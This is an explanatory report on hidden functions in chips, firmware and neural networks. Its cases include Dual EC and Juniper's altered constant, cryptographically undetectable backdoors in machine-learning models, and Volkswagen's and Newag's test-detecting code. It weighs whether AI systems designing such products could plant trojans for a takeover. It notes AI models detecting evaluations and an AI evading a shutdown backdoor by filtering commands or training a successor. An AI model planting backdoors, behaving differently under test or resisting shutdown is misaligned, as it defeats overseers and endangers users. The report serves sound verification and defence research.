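Engineers can measure whether such a pattern works, even if they can't explain why, by feeding in signals at many frequencies and recording the output. A shape made only of metal has no memory and no switches, so it can't detect a password or count to a million. Its response to a sweep of frequencies largely determines its response to any other signal. The transistors in an amplifier complicate this, and a tester who checked only the advertised frequencies might miss an unwanted response at others. Even so, such a circuit has little capacity to hold a trojan with a long trigger.

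In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a form of artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He gave the circuit 100 logic cells in a corner of an FPGA and no clock, which a human designer would normally use to measure time. A program loaded random configurations onto the real chip, kept the ones that did best, and combined and altered them over several thousand generations until one could separate the tones.

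Some cells in the winning circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They seem to have influenced their neighbours through a physical effect that digital designers normally ignore, perhaps electromagnetic coupling or interaction via the power supply. The same configuration also performed worse on a different part of the same chip, and nobody could have predicted either result from the netlist alone.

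Thompson's circuit was strange, but it had no hidden function. The program had selected it for telling two tones apart, and anyone could measure how well it did that. Trojans, by contrast, can be easy to read. AES-T800 is ordinary Verilog, with a file named after its trigger. A function is hidden when the circuit behaves differently under a condition the reviewer hasn't tried, and tidy code can contain such a condition as easily as messy code can.

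Strange designs do make trojans harder to spot. A tool that searches for logic with no apparent purpose might well flag Thompson's disconnected cells, and an engineer who removed them would damage a working circuit. After a few such mistakes, engineers may stop asking about the odd parts of AI-designed chips, which would make it easier for an attacker to hide a trojan there. A cautious buyer could refuse any design that engineers can't explain, but that would rule out Princeton's amplifier.

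### The dispute over checking and producing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that checking work is usually easier than producing it. This is often true of everyday work. For example, reviewing a scientific paper tends to be easier than writing one. If it is also true of AI systems' work, people can delegate a great deal to them without having to trust them.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, pointed out in reply that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. He concludes that checking can be the harder task when the checker has to be right about every possible input, especially when an adversary is looking for cases the checker will get wrong. He argues that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things.

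Others in the discussion also thought the adversary was the real problem. One pointed out that anyone can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm how it was made. An attacker who plants a trigger has a similar advantage, because the attacker chose the value and the reviewer has to search for it.

Christiano replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If he asked for a program that stops and received one he couldn't follow, he would send it back. An adversary might write one that looks obviously fine and isn't, but Christiano expected that someone else could show him the trick. He agreed that confirming that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but said that once somebody has found a flaw, confirming it is usually easy. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious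 programs, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

The shortage of counterexamples did not reassure Wentworth, because people would mostly fail to notice a flaw that was hard to verify. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, which would at least be possible to find. A third participant said that an AI system that keeps reporting flaws is useful, but at some point it will report that there are none left, and people will need a reason to believe it.

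The two also disagree about everyday products. A commenter argued that a buyer can easily tell whether a chair is comfortable without being able to build one. Wentworth answered that a badly arranged desk and chair can seem fine until the owner's neck starts to hurt, and that the properties people can easily check are rarely all the ones they care about. The slow branches that Design Conductor sometimes produced are a good example from chip design.

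When something is hard to check, engineers sometimes restrict what they accept. One participant mentioned that many websites accept a simpler format instead of HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. Chip buyers could similarly require a design style that leaves few places to hide anything, or ask the designer to supply a machine-checked proof with the chip.

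### One adder, two questions

One circuit that Design Conductor 2.0 produced is small enough to try both views on. It adds or subtracts two 32-bit numbers and outputs the result 11 clock cycles later. The system spent about nine hours on it and tested it on 918,000 cases against a model based on a standard mathematics library.

A reviewer can confirm that the circuit adds correctly without understanding how it works. Anyone who distrusts the agent's tests can write new ones in an afternoon and compare the circuit's answers with an ordinary computer's. Checking the adder's sums takes far less ingenuity than making it run at 896 MHz, so Christiano is right on this question.

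The tests cover only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs of numbers. This is enough to catch most accidental errors, since a rounding mistake usually affects many sums, but the tests would almost certainly miss a deliberate exception for one pair. Formal verification can rule out such an exception in a circuit as small and familiar as an adder by proving that every sum is right.

But an adder can get every sum right and still have a hidden function. It might leak the numbers it adds through its power use, or draw a surge of current after a certain sequence of inputs and disturb the circuits around it. To confirm that it does nothing else, a reviewer would have to rule out every such effect for every possible sequence, which is the situation Wentworth describes.

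The reviewer can still rule out many hidden functions by examining the adder's structure. According to Design Conductor's description, the adder has no feedback paths that return a signal to an earlier stage. Design Conductor is itself under suspicion, but an ordinary program can check the netlist for loops. Without loops, the adder keeps no trace of a pair of numbers after 11 ticks, so it can't contain a counter or wait for a date. If every result also takes exactly 11 ticks, the adder can't send a message by varying the timing of its results. These checks apply Christiano's policy of sending back anything that isn't obviously fine, which works rather well for an adder.

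The remaining possibility is a trigger that depends on up to 11 consecutive pairs of numbers, or 704 bits, with a payload that acts through some physical effect. The reviewer can look for that too, but would need a complete list of the physical effects that might matter, and Thompson's circuit used an effect that its designer had not thought of.

Size is a bigger obstacle. The adder uses 437 lookup tables, the small blocks of configurable logic in an FPGA. An engineer who spent a minute on each could account for all of them in a working day. The smallest version of the accelerator has 500,619, which would take about four years of full-time work at the same rate. A rule against loops wouldn't help either, because an accelerator that handles a language model's stored data needs circuits with memory.

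A second AI system could search the accelerator much faster. If it reported that a certain sequence of inputs makes the circuit leak data, an engineer could feed in that sequence and measure the leak. The engineer would have no comparably simple way to test a report that the circuit was clean. Christiano accepts that some fraud will get through, but argues that delegation can work if there is a meaningful chance of catching it. That may be true of an AI system that does many small jobs and is removed when someone catches it cheating. The argument is weaker for a chip that goes into a million factory controllers, because an attacker might need to succeed only once.

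## Backdoors that full inspection may not reveal

A reviewer can miss a hidden function because there is too much to read or because nobody understands the design. Cryptographers have studied a different problem, in which a reviewer reads and understands everything but still can't tell whether there is a backdoor, because the answer depends on whether somebody kept a secret number. A random-number generator that the US government recommended for years had this problem. Theorems from 2022 describe a similar problem in neural networks, which a robot or factory controller may contain.

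### Two points on a curve

The random-number generators that supply encryption keys usually use a fixed procedure to expand a small secret number, called the state, into a long stream that looks random. Anyone who learns the state can compute the rest of the stream and work out the keys.

Dual EC DRBG is a generator of this kind. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. This is quick to calculate even when s has 256 bits, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover s from P and sP in a reasonable time. Much of today's encryption relies on that difficulty.

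The standard comes with two fixed points, P and Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, sets out how the generator uses them. If s is the current state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each round has two steps:

1. The generator calculates x(sQ), drops the first two of its 32 bytes and outputs the other 30.
2. It calculates x(sP), which becomes the next state.

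Some number d links the two points, so that P = dQ. Someone who knows d can turn an output into the next state:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The eavesdropper must guess the two missing bytes, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, candidates for sQ. Multiplying each candidate by d gives a possible next state, and the eavesdropper finds the right one by comparing the output each state would produce with the generator's later output. The eavesdropper can then predict everything the generator produces, but can't recover what it produced earlier.

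The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic with remainders. Let Q be 7 and d be 5, so that P is 5 × 7 = 35, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. If the state is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84, and the next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which leaves 16. An eavesdropper who sees 84 can multiply it by 5 to get 420, and therefore the next state, 16, without learning the current one. Anyone can find d in this example by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody is known to have a practical way to do the equivalent division on the elliptic curve.

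A reviewer can't tell from the points whether anyone knows d. P was already a standard point, so a dishonest designer would pick a secret number, multiply P by it to get Q, and use the same number to work out d. An honest designer would pick Q at random. Either way, the published Q would look ordinary and d would exist. Even a reviewer who somehow computed d would learn only that the attack was possible, not whether the designer had known d.

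In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, showed at a conference what someone who knew d could do, but they had no mathematical way to find out whether anyone knew it. The NSA had generated the standard's default Q, and the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *on juniper backdoor* (2015) that nobody had ever been able to determine how.

The evidence about intent came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In September 2013 the New York Times used them in an article that strongly implied the NSA had engineered the weakness. The article did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 standard with a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC, whose points had been public and unchanged for seven years.

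### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

In October 2008, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls, which companies use to encrypt traffic between their offices. After the Snowden story, Juniper told customers that they should be safe because it used its own Q and because it passed the output through a second generator, which would hide the raw numbers that an attacker needs.

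Checkoway and colleagues later reverse-engineered the firmware and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Its code was in a loop that was supposed to run until a counter passed 31, but another routine had already set the counter to 32, so the raw Dual EC output went straight to the rest of the system. The accredited laboratory that had certified the product missed the bug, and so did several experienced researchers who knew the code probably had one.

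The firewall openly sends a random value at the start of each connection, and the 2008 release also lengthened this value from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes for the calculation to be feasible. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. The changes may have been a series of accidents, but Juniper has declined to explain them or to describe how it generated its Q.

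In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different point and updated the built-in self-test to match. The new Q went out in official releases for more than three years, including while Juniper was assuring customers that it used its own Q. The company announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Testing the output would not have revealed the change, because numbers from the altered firmware appear to be indistinguishable from those of earlier versions to anyone who does not know d.

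To check that the attack was practical, the researchers bought a firewall and installed a Q for which they knew d. They then decrypted connections in three configurations, using only the recorded traffic of each connection.

Someone who has the earlier source code can find a swapped constant with a simple text comparison, but this shows only that Q changed, not whether the original Q was safe. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, although somebody may know the d for that value too. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results. If an AI system wrote the first version of a device's firmware, it would also choose the original constants.

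The Juniper case is strong evidence that a tiny hidden change can survive for years in a security product that is widely used, including by the US government. It is weaker evidence for the takeover scenario, because the altered Q mainly let an eavesdropper read traffic. A separate unauthorised change added a fixed password that gave administrator access, which came closer to letting an outsider control the devices.

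### Neural networks with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether something similar could happen in a neural network. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

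The first theorem covers a bank that can only submit applications to the model and see its decisions. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography needs them. The dishonest company adds a digital signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as the message and part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the decision. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find, in any feasible amount of time, an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

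That remains true even if the bank can read the model's code, although the bank might then notice the signature check and ask what it was for. In the earlier trojans, an engineer who found a circuit comparing its input with a fixed 64-bit value could read off the value and test it. Finding the signature check reveals only the public half of the key, which doesn't help the bank trigger the backdoor. Watching the company use the backdoor doesn't help either, because each application needs its own signature.

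The second theorem covers a bank with full access to the model, including every weight (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and the training data. It is much stronger, but it applies to a particular method called random Fourier features. A model of this type calculates

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and gᵢ·x means multiplying it entry by entry with another list, gᵢ, and adding the results. The training procedure draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer with a secret key k draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution, so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half for every i. Adding k to any input then shifts each term by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term changes sign, so the sum does too and the answer flips.

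Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient method can tell the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones, even with the complete model, if certain lattice problems are hard, including for quantum computers. These problems involve finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Training follows the agreed procedure exactly on the agreed data, so the bank would find nothing wrong if it audited either. However, this backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

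### The assumptions after autumn 2026

AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in the second half of 2026, and one result concerned lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that designers use structured lattices because they make encryption more efficient, and that the algorithm exploits this structure. Ryan sees no practical attack on the encryption standards that use these lattices.

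The theorem about full access relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any such structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for those systems. The group also mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard logic problems are, but these also target structured lattices. The theorem's assumption therefore still stands and, if anything, has slightly more support than before.

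The query-only theorem is harder to undermine because it works with any one-way function. If one signature scheme fails, an attacker can use another. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and include signature schemes. If elliptic curves were among the affected systems, someone with the method might be able to calculate Dual EC's d, though that wouldn't reveal who knew it in 2006.

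Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also give a version of the backdoor for a simple neural network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections, a problem the lattice results do not address.

Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical issues in the 2022 paper, and that further work is needed to clarify the situation. He doesn't describe the issues, so it is unclear whether the proofs need only small repairs or the main results are weaker than claimed.

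### From a theorem to a real controller

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built small versions of the full-access backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Six statistical comparisons with a clean model showed no significant difference. The two models were about equally accurate, at 68.8 and 68.4 per cent. The correct key flipped 86.9 per cent of the answers in the first version and over 99 per cent in an improved one.

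A random fake key also flipped about half of the answers. The models were evidently so sensitive that an attacker could have disrupted them without a backdoor and needed the real key only to choose the result. The experiment was also too small to test whether the backdoor would stay hidden from a determined cryptographer. The keys altered at most 40 of the input's numbers, while NIST's lattice standards use dimensions of 512 or more. Collins and colleagues say their results do not show that the sizes they tested are cryptographically meaningful. They add that an attacker who reused a key might leave a pattern in the input records.

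Suppose a factory controller uses a neural network to decide from a camera image whether somebody is standing too close to a press. With a backdoor, a slight change to the image could make the network classify the area as clear. But an attacker who controls the camera's firmware doesn't need a backdoor, since the camera could send an old picture of an empty floor. The backdoor is more useful to someone who can influence the image only a little, perhaps by putting a pattern on a passing crate, though that allows much less precise changes than adding exact numbers to the network's input.

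The theorems don't show that ordinary trained networks contain backdoors of this kind. Honestly generated random numbers would almost never line up with a secret key by chance. Training also adjusts every layer of most networks, unlike those in the second theorem, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the full-access backdoors could survive that. The theorems also don't show that ordinary circuits hide such functions. A signature check would add logic to a chip, and someone with the full design could find it.

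There is also no evidence here that an AI system could plant such a backdoor unnoticed while doing its normal work. The second theorem guarantees that the finished model shows no sign of the backdoor, but the AI would still have to run a program that draws the doctored numbers, and that program might appear in its logs. The AI would also have to store the key somewhere that it, or the backdoor's intended user, could find years later. An investigator may therefore learn more from records of how a network was made than from its weights.

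### Numbers that anyone can regenerate

Juniper could have removed most of the doubt about its Q by generating it in a way that anyone could repeat. A designer can do this by applying a hash function (a one-way function that turns any text into a number of fixed length) to a public phrase and using the result to select a point on the curve. The designer then has no better chance than anyone else of finding d.

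A dishonest designer might try many phrases and publish the one that gives a convenient result. This would hardly help with Dual EC, because the designer knows d for only a tiny fraction of the roughly 2^256 possible points. It would work much better if, say, one constant in a million had a weakness known only to the designer, since a computer could quickly try a million phrases.

For a neural network, the customer can supply the random numbers and ask the trainer to prove that it used them correctly. Several independent servers could instead generate the numbers together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the method suits customers who are buying only computing power. If the trainer also supplies the expertise, as an AI system that designs the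 network would, the customer has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking whether there are any germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how a defender might get rid of a backdoor that nobody can detect. Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers, keeping remainders as in the example above, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

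(x + u) + (y − u).

The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. All three results are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time.

This method could also help with the 32-bit adder that Design Conductor 2.0 produced. If an attacker had made the adder give a wrong sum for one particular pair of numbers, the user would almost never submit that pair, because u changes the inputs each time. The user wouldn't need to know which pair it was. But every sum would take at least three operations. The method also corrects only wrong answers, so it wouldn't stop an adder from leaking its inputs through its power use.

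The paper extends the idea to models whose correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a linear one. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random inputs on a line with it, queries the suspect model on both, and extrapolates from the two answers to the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional false answers. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, but the errors do. In the basic version, a model with n variables must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs for the defender's answers to be accurate to within δ, so with 100 variables the model's error limit is 2,000 times smaller than the defender's.

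The defender has to know what sort of pattern the correct answers follow, but doesn't have to trust the model. Knowing this might be realistic for a network that predicts temperature from a few sensor readings, but is much less so for one that recognises people in camera images. The paper shows that no method can work without some assumption about the data.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Paul Christiano and three colleagues, also reaches a mixed conclusion. It studies a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor that has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against the backdoor is as hard as learning the correct function. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but impossible for types of model rich enough for their workings to be hidden, as they are in a deliberately scrambled program.

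A more familiar approach is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, so that small changes have little effect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can work if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes can be. However, an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues are more pessimistic because the model's maker could have corrupted its answers for every input near the target, so that averaging them still gives the corrupted answer.

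### Replacing the suspect part

If a buyer can't tell whether a part is safe, the simplest solution is often to replace it. This is fairly easy for a random-number generator, because there are well-studied alternatives and the rest of the product doesn't depend on which one it uses. The buyer still has to check that the replacement is running. Juniper thought a second generator was protecting its customers, but for years that generator never ran.

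Replacing a suspect neural network means training another one, which takes data, computing power and expertise. A buyer who had all of these might not have needed an outside supplier. Training the suspect network a little further may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training of the usual kind has no effect on it. An attentive buyer would notice that the training had changed nothing.

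Aaronson considers how AI developers could use an undetectable backdoor themselves, as a secret command to shut a model down if it starts to harm people. The model might be unable to find the command in its own weights, but it could still surround itself with a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown order, or train a successor that lacks the command. Buyers of a suspect network can likewise filter its inputs or train a replacement. But if the AI system that built the original also trains the replacement, it can plant the same backdoor again.

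## Firmware that changes its behaviour with its surroundings: Volkswagen and Newag

Firmware that reads sensors can hide a function without any cryptography, because the readings often reveal whether somebody is testing the product. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust fully only during official emissions tests. In Poland, researchers found code that stopped passenger trains from running after they had been in a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denies putting it there. Both cases are about money rather than a takeover, but they are among the best-documented examples of hidden functions in machines that the public used every day.

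### How the engine firmware recognised a test

Regulators test a new car model on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car must follow a published speed profile. The American city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and simulates a 17.77 km trip with frequent stops. Because the profile is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know it exactly.

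*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyses the firmware of the engine control unit, the computer that controls when fuel is injected and how the exhaust is treated. Bosch built the unit and wrote its code, and car makers adapted it to each model by setting numerical constants. One block of the code is called "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is Volkswagen. It outputs 1 in test mode and 0 in normal driving.

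When the engine starts, the value becomes 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil are all between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hPa, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start meets these conditions. The firmware then checks for signs that rule out a test, such as too many engine revolutions or too much time since the driver first pressed the accelerator.

The most elaborate check compares the distance the car has covered with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gives the minimum and maximum distance for each moment of a known test. Once the car has gone outside every pair, the value changes to 0. A driver who goes straight onto a motorway at 120 km/h covers 20 km in ten minutes, which is farther than the whole FTP-75 test in a third of its time, so the car leaves that test's curves early.

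Firmware from 2007 had five pairs of curves, and later versions had ten. Some pairs were loose. One matched ten different official tests, so it would also have matched a good deal of ordinary driving. Firmware released in December 2014 added a steering check to three of the pairs. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, the firmware ruled out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

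The firmware is designed to err only towards detecting a test. If it mistakes a quiet drive for a test, the car runs cleaner than its maker intended for a few minutes, but if it mistakes a test for ordinary driving, the car could fail. General Motors had used a much cruder form of test detection in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, when official tests took place with the air conditioning off. Switching it on changed the fuel mixture and raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine.

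In Volkswagen's cars, the value switched the engine between two sets of constants. Among other things, this changed exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. More recirculation means less nitrogen oxide but more soot, and the soot wears out the particulate filter. According to a legal complaint by the State of New York, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, instead of the required 120,000. Outside the test, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

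Most hardware trojans stay dormant in normal use until a rare event triggers them. In Volkswagen's cars, the payload ran for most of the car's life and switched off during the rare event, which was the official test. The cars would have passed that test however often it was repeated, but half an hour of driving on an ordinary road with independent instruments could reveal the problem.

### Measurements on the road

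In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University did roughly that for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met it on the dynamometer. Their report came out in May 2014.

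California's air regulator was already investigating the cars when the firmware with the steering check came out that December and made the test recognition more precise. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen of evading its tests.

The distance curves first appear in firmware from May 2007, so the code escaped official notice for about eight years. Contag and colleagues report that the cars themselves went undetected for at least six years, across a dozen models.

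It is less clear how many people knew. Contag's team found strong evidence that Bosch created the code and Volkswagen enabled it, but a programmer who worked on an "acoustic condition" may not have known what it was for. US prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, when the company agreed to plead guilty, and a German court convicted four former managers in May 2025. More people than these probably knew, because somebody had to keep the curves up to date across all those models.

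Road measurements can't settle whether a manufacturer cheated. An inspector has to look at the code to tell a concealed function from a disputed legal exemption. An article from the University of Michigan reports that when the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 other diesel models in real driving, about 90 per cent exceeded a limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. But those manufacturers had not hidden the software responsible, which they claimed fell under legal exemptions, for example to protect the engine.

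### Searching 963 firmware images

Contag and colleagues collected firmware from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars' engines. The same enthusiasts trade Bosch's internal documentation, which describes what each block of the code does. In one such document, the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of 8,771.

With this help, the team figured out by hand how the test recognition worked, then wrote a program called CurveDiff to find it elsewhere. CurveDiff searches for code that looks up the same time value on two different curves and uses the results as limits for a third number. The search requires no knowledge of how the engine works. CurveDiff then extracts the curves and compares them with the published test cycles.

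The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images; 20 took too long and 19 could not be processed, which left 924. In 406 of these (44 per cent), it found a potential defeat device, the legal term for a function that weakens emission controls in normal use. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of the 406. The other 73 contained the code, but with every curve set so that no journey could match it. In at least 247 images, the acoustic condition actually changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation.

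The 44 per cent is a share of the images the team could get, not of the cars on the road. Some images were from as late as October 2016, more than a year after the scandal broke, although Contag and colleagues caution that further conditions may affect whether the device operates. Analysing an image took under two minutes on average, so the whole collection needed little more than a day of computing.

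The search was fast because the team already knew what to look for. A Fiat 500X with the same Bosch unit had no distance curves, so CurveDiff would not have flagged it. The researchers found its device by reading the documentation and the firmware. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about the length of an official test, the car could clean its nitrogen oxide trap according to one set of rules. After that it used only a second set. Bosch's document labelled the two branches "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, which may be literally true because a timer only measures time.

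### The trains that would not leave the workshop

In 2017, Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland. Four years later, the railway asked for bids to overhaul them. Newag bid, but the contract went to SPS Mieczkowski, an independent workshop. After SPS did the work, the trains would not move, although their computers showed no error.

BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* describes the dispute that followed. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. With its six longest trains out of service, the railway had to cut its timetable. SPS owed penalties for each day of delay, which eventually totalled 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The railway decided that SPS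 didn't know how to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them working. Meanwhile, someone at SPS had searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking contests.

SPS had no source code to give the hackers. According to Newag, they swapped control computers between trains, broke through technical protections and decompiled the software, using a program to turn machine code back into something like source code. Swapping computers is a sensible way to start, because a fault that moves with the computer can't be in the motors or the wiring. MrTick, q3k and Redford report in *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* that they found code of this kind in a series of trains, all of which had stopped a few days after reaching an "unauthorized" workshop. They eventually unlocked trains with a script called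 unlock.py.

The simplest lock was a timer. PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now* reports that a train locked itself if it went more than ten days without running at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes. A long overhaul would trigger the lock, but so would other long stops, and there were false alarms. A later version waited 21 days and also used the GPS receiver to check whether the train was at one of several sites belonging to Newag's main competitors, including an SPS workshop.

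Another lock depended on the date. 404 Media's *Polish hackers explain exactly how they fixed trains that the manufacturer bricked* describes code that was meant to disable a train's compressor on 21 December, and a train did have a compressor fault that day. Notes from Poland gives the date as 21 November. Both dates would fit a rule that the lock applies from the 21st in November and December, but neither account mentions such a rule.

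As with Volkswagen's curves, later versions of the locks were targeted more precisely. This reduced accidental activations but made an innocent explanation much harder. An idle timer could plausibly be a safety feature, but it is hard to think of a safety reason for a list of competitors' workshops.

### Newag's answer

Newag writes in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) that it has never added anything designed to make its trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It blames SPS for taking on the job without a licence for the control software and suggests that illegal hacking may have caused the anomalies. It also argues that it had no motive, because servicing is only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation.

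The argument about motive is weak, since Newag had bid for this contract and lost. The argument about hacking doesn't fit the timing, because SPS turned to the hackers only after the trains had stopped. Newag also admits in its lawsuit that the hackers did not modify the software in the trains' controllers, according to a report republished by mjd.id.au (2024), although a spokesman had earlier hinted that they might have added the locking code themselves. If so, the code they found was there before they arrived. That doesn't show who wrote it or which manager, if any, asked for it.

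*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking almost six million zloty. In a programme note for the Chaos Computer Club's 2024 congress, the researchers counted six official investigations, two of them criminal, and mentioned new cases from other railways. They also wrote that train operators had told parliamentary hearings they paid Newag over €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took ten minutes.

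Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has separately been auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024, according to its announcement *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. These proceedings deal with different questions, so a court could find that the hackers infringed Newag's copyright without deciding who wrote the locks.

### If an AI system had written the firmware

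A product that can tell a test from real use can pass the test and behave differently afterwards. This applies to engines and trains, and some experiments suggest it also applies to AI models that detect signs of being evaluated. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, told UC San Diego that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. An inspector could drive a route slightly different from the official one and see whether emissions jump, since without cheating software they should change only slightly. D’Argenio and Köhl survey mathematical methods for designing such tests and for checking the control software directly. Both approaches help against firmware that misbehaves in ordinary use, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

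Measurements in normal use help much less against a function that stays inactive until it receives a signal. Volkswagen's software had to raise emissions in everyday driving, because its purpose was to improve everyday performance, and an instrument that didn't depend on the car's computer could measure those emissions at the exhaust pipe. An AI system preparing a takeover would gain nothing from daily misbehaviour. A robot could behave perfectly in the laboratory, on the road and in the factory until the signal came, and an inspector who measured it in normal use for eight years would find nothing.

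SPS also had a strong reason to investigate, because it was losing money, its reputation was at stake, and it knew that it had repaired the trains properly. While a hidden function is dormant, nobody has a comparable reason to pay for an inspection. When the trains stopped, the railway first blamed SPS and paid the manufacturer to inspect them. An owner could easily make the same mistake by relying on an AI system to diagnose faults in machines that the same system programmed.

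The investigators also benefited from people's need to coordinate. Bosch and its customers had to agree on what each constant did, so somebody wrote it down, and the documents leaked. An AI system that wrote the code and chose the constants could leave the hidden part out of the documentation. However, a company that uses AI to write firmware should have the source code, every earlier version and a log of the work, none of which SPS had. Those records would help most if the AI could not edit them.

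### Cheaper reverse engineering

In both cases, specialists found the function by reading machine code, which was slow work that few people could do. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) presents a system in which language-model agents analyse firmware together, and *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with human reverse engineers.

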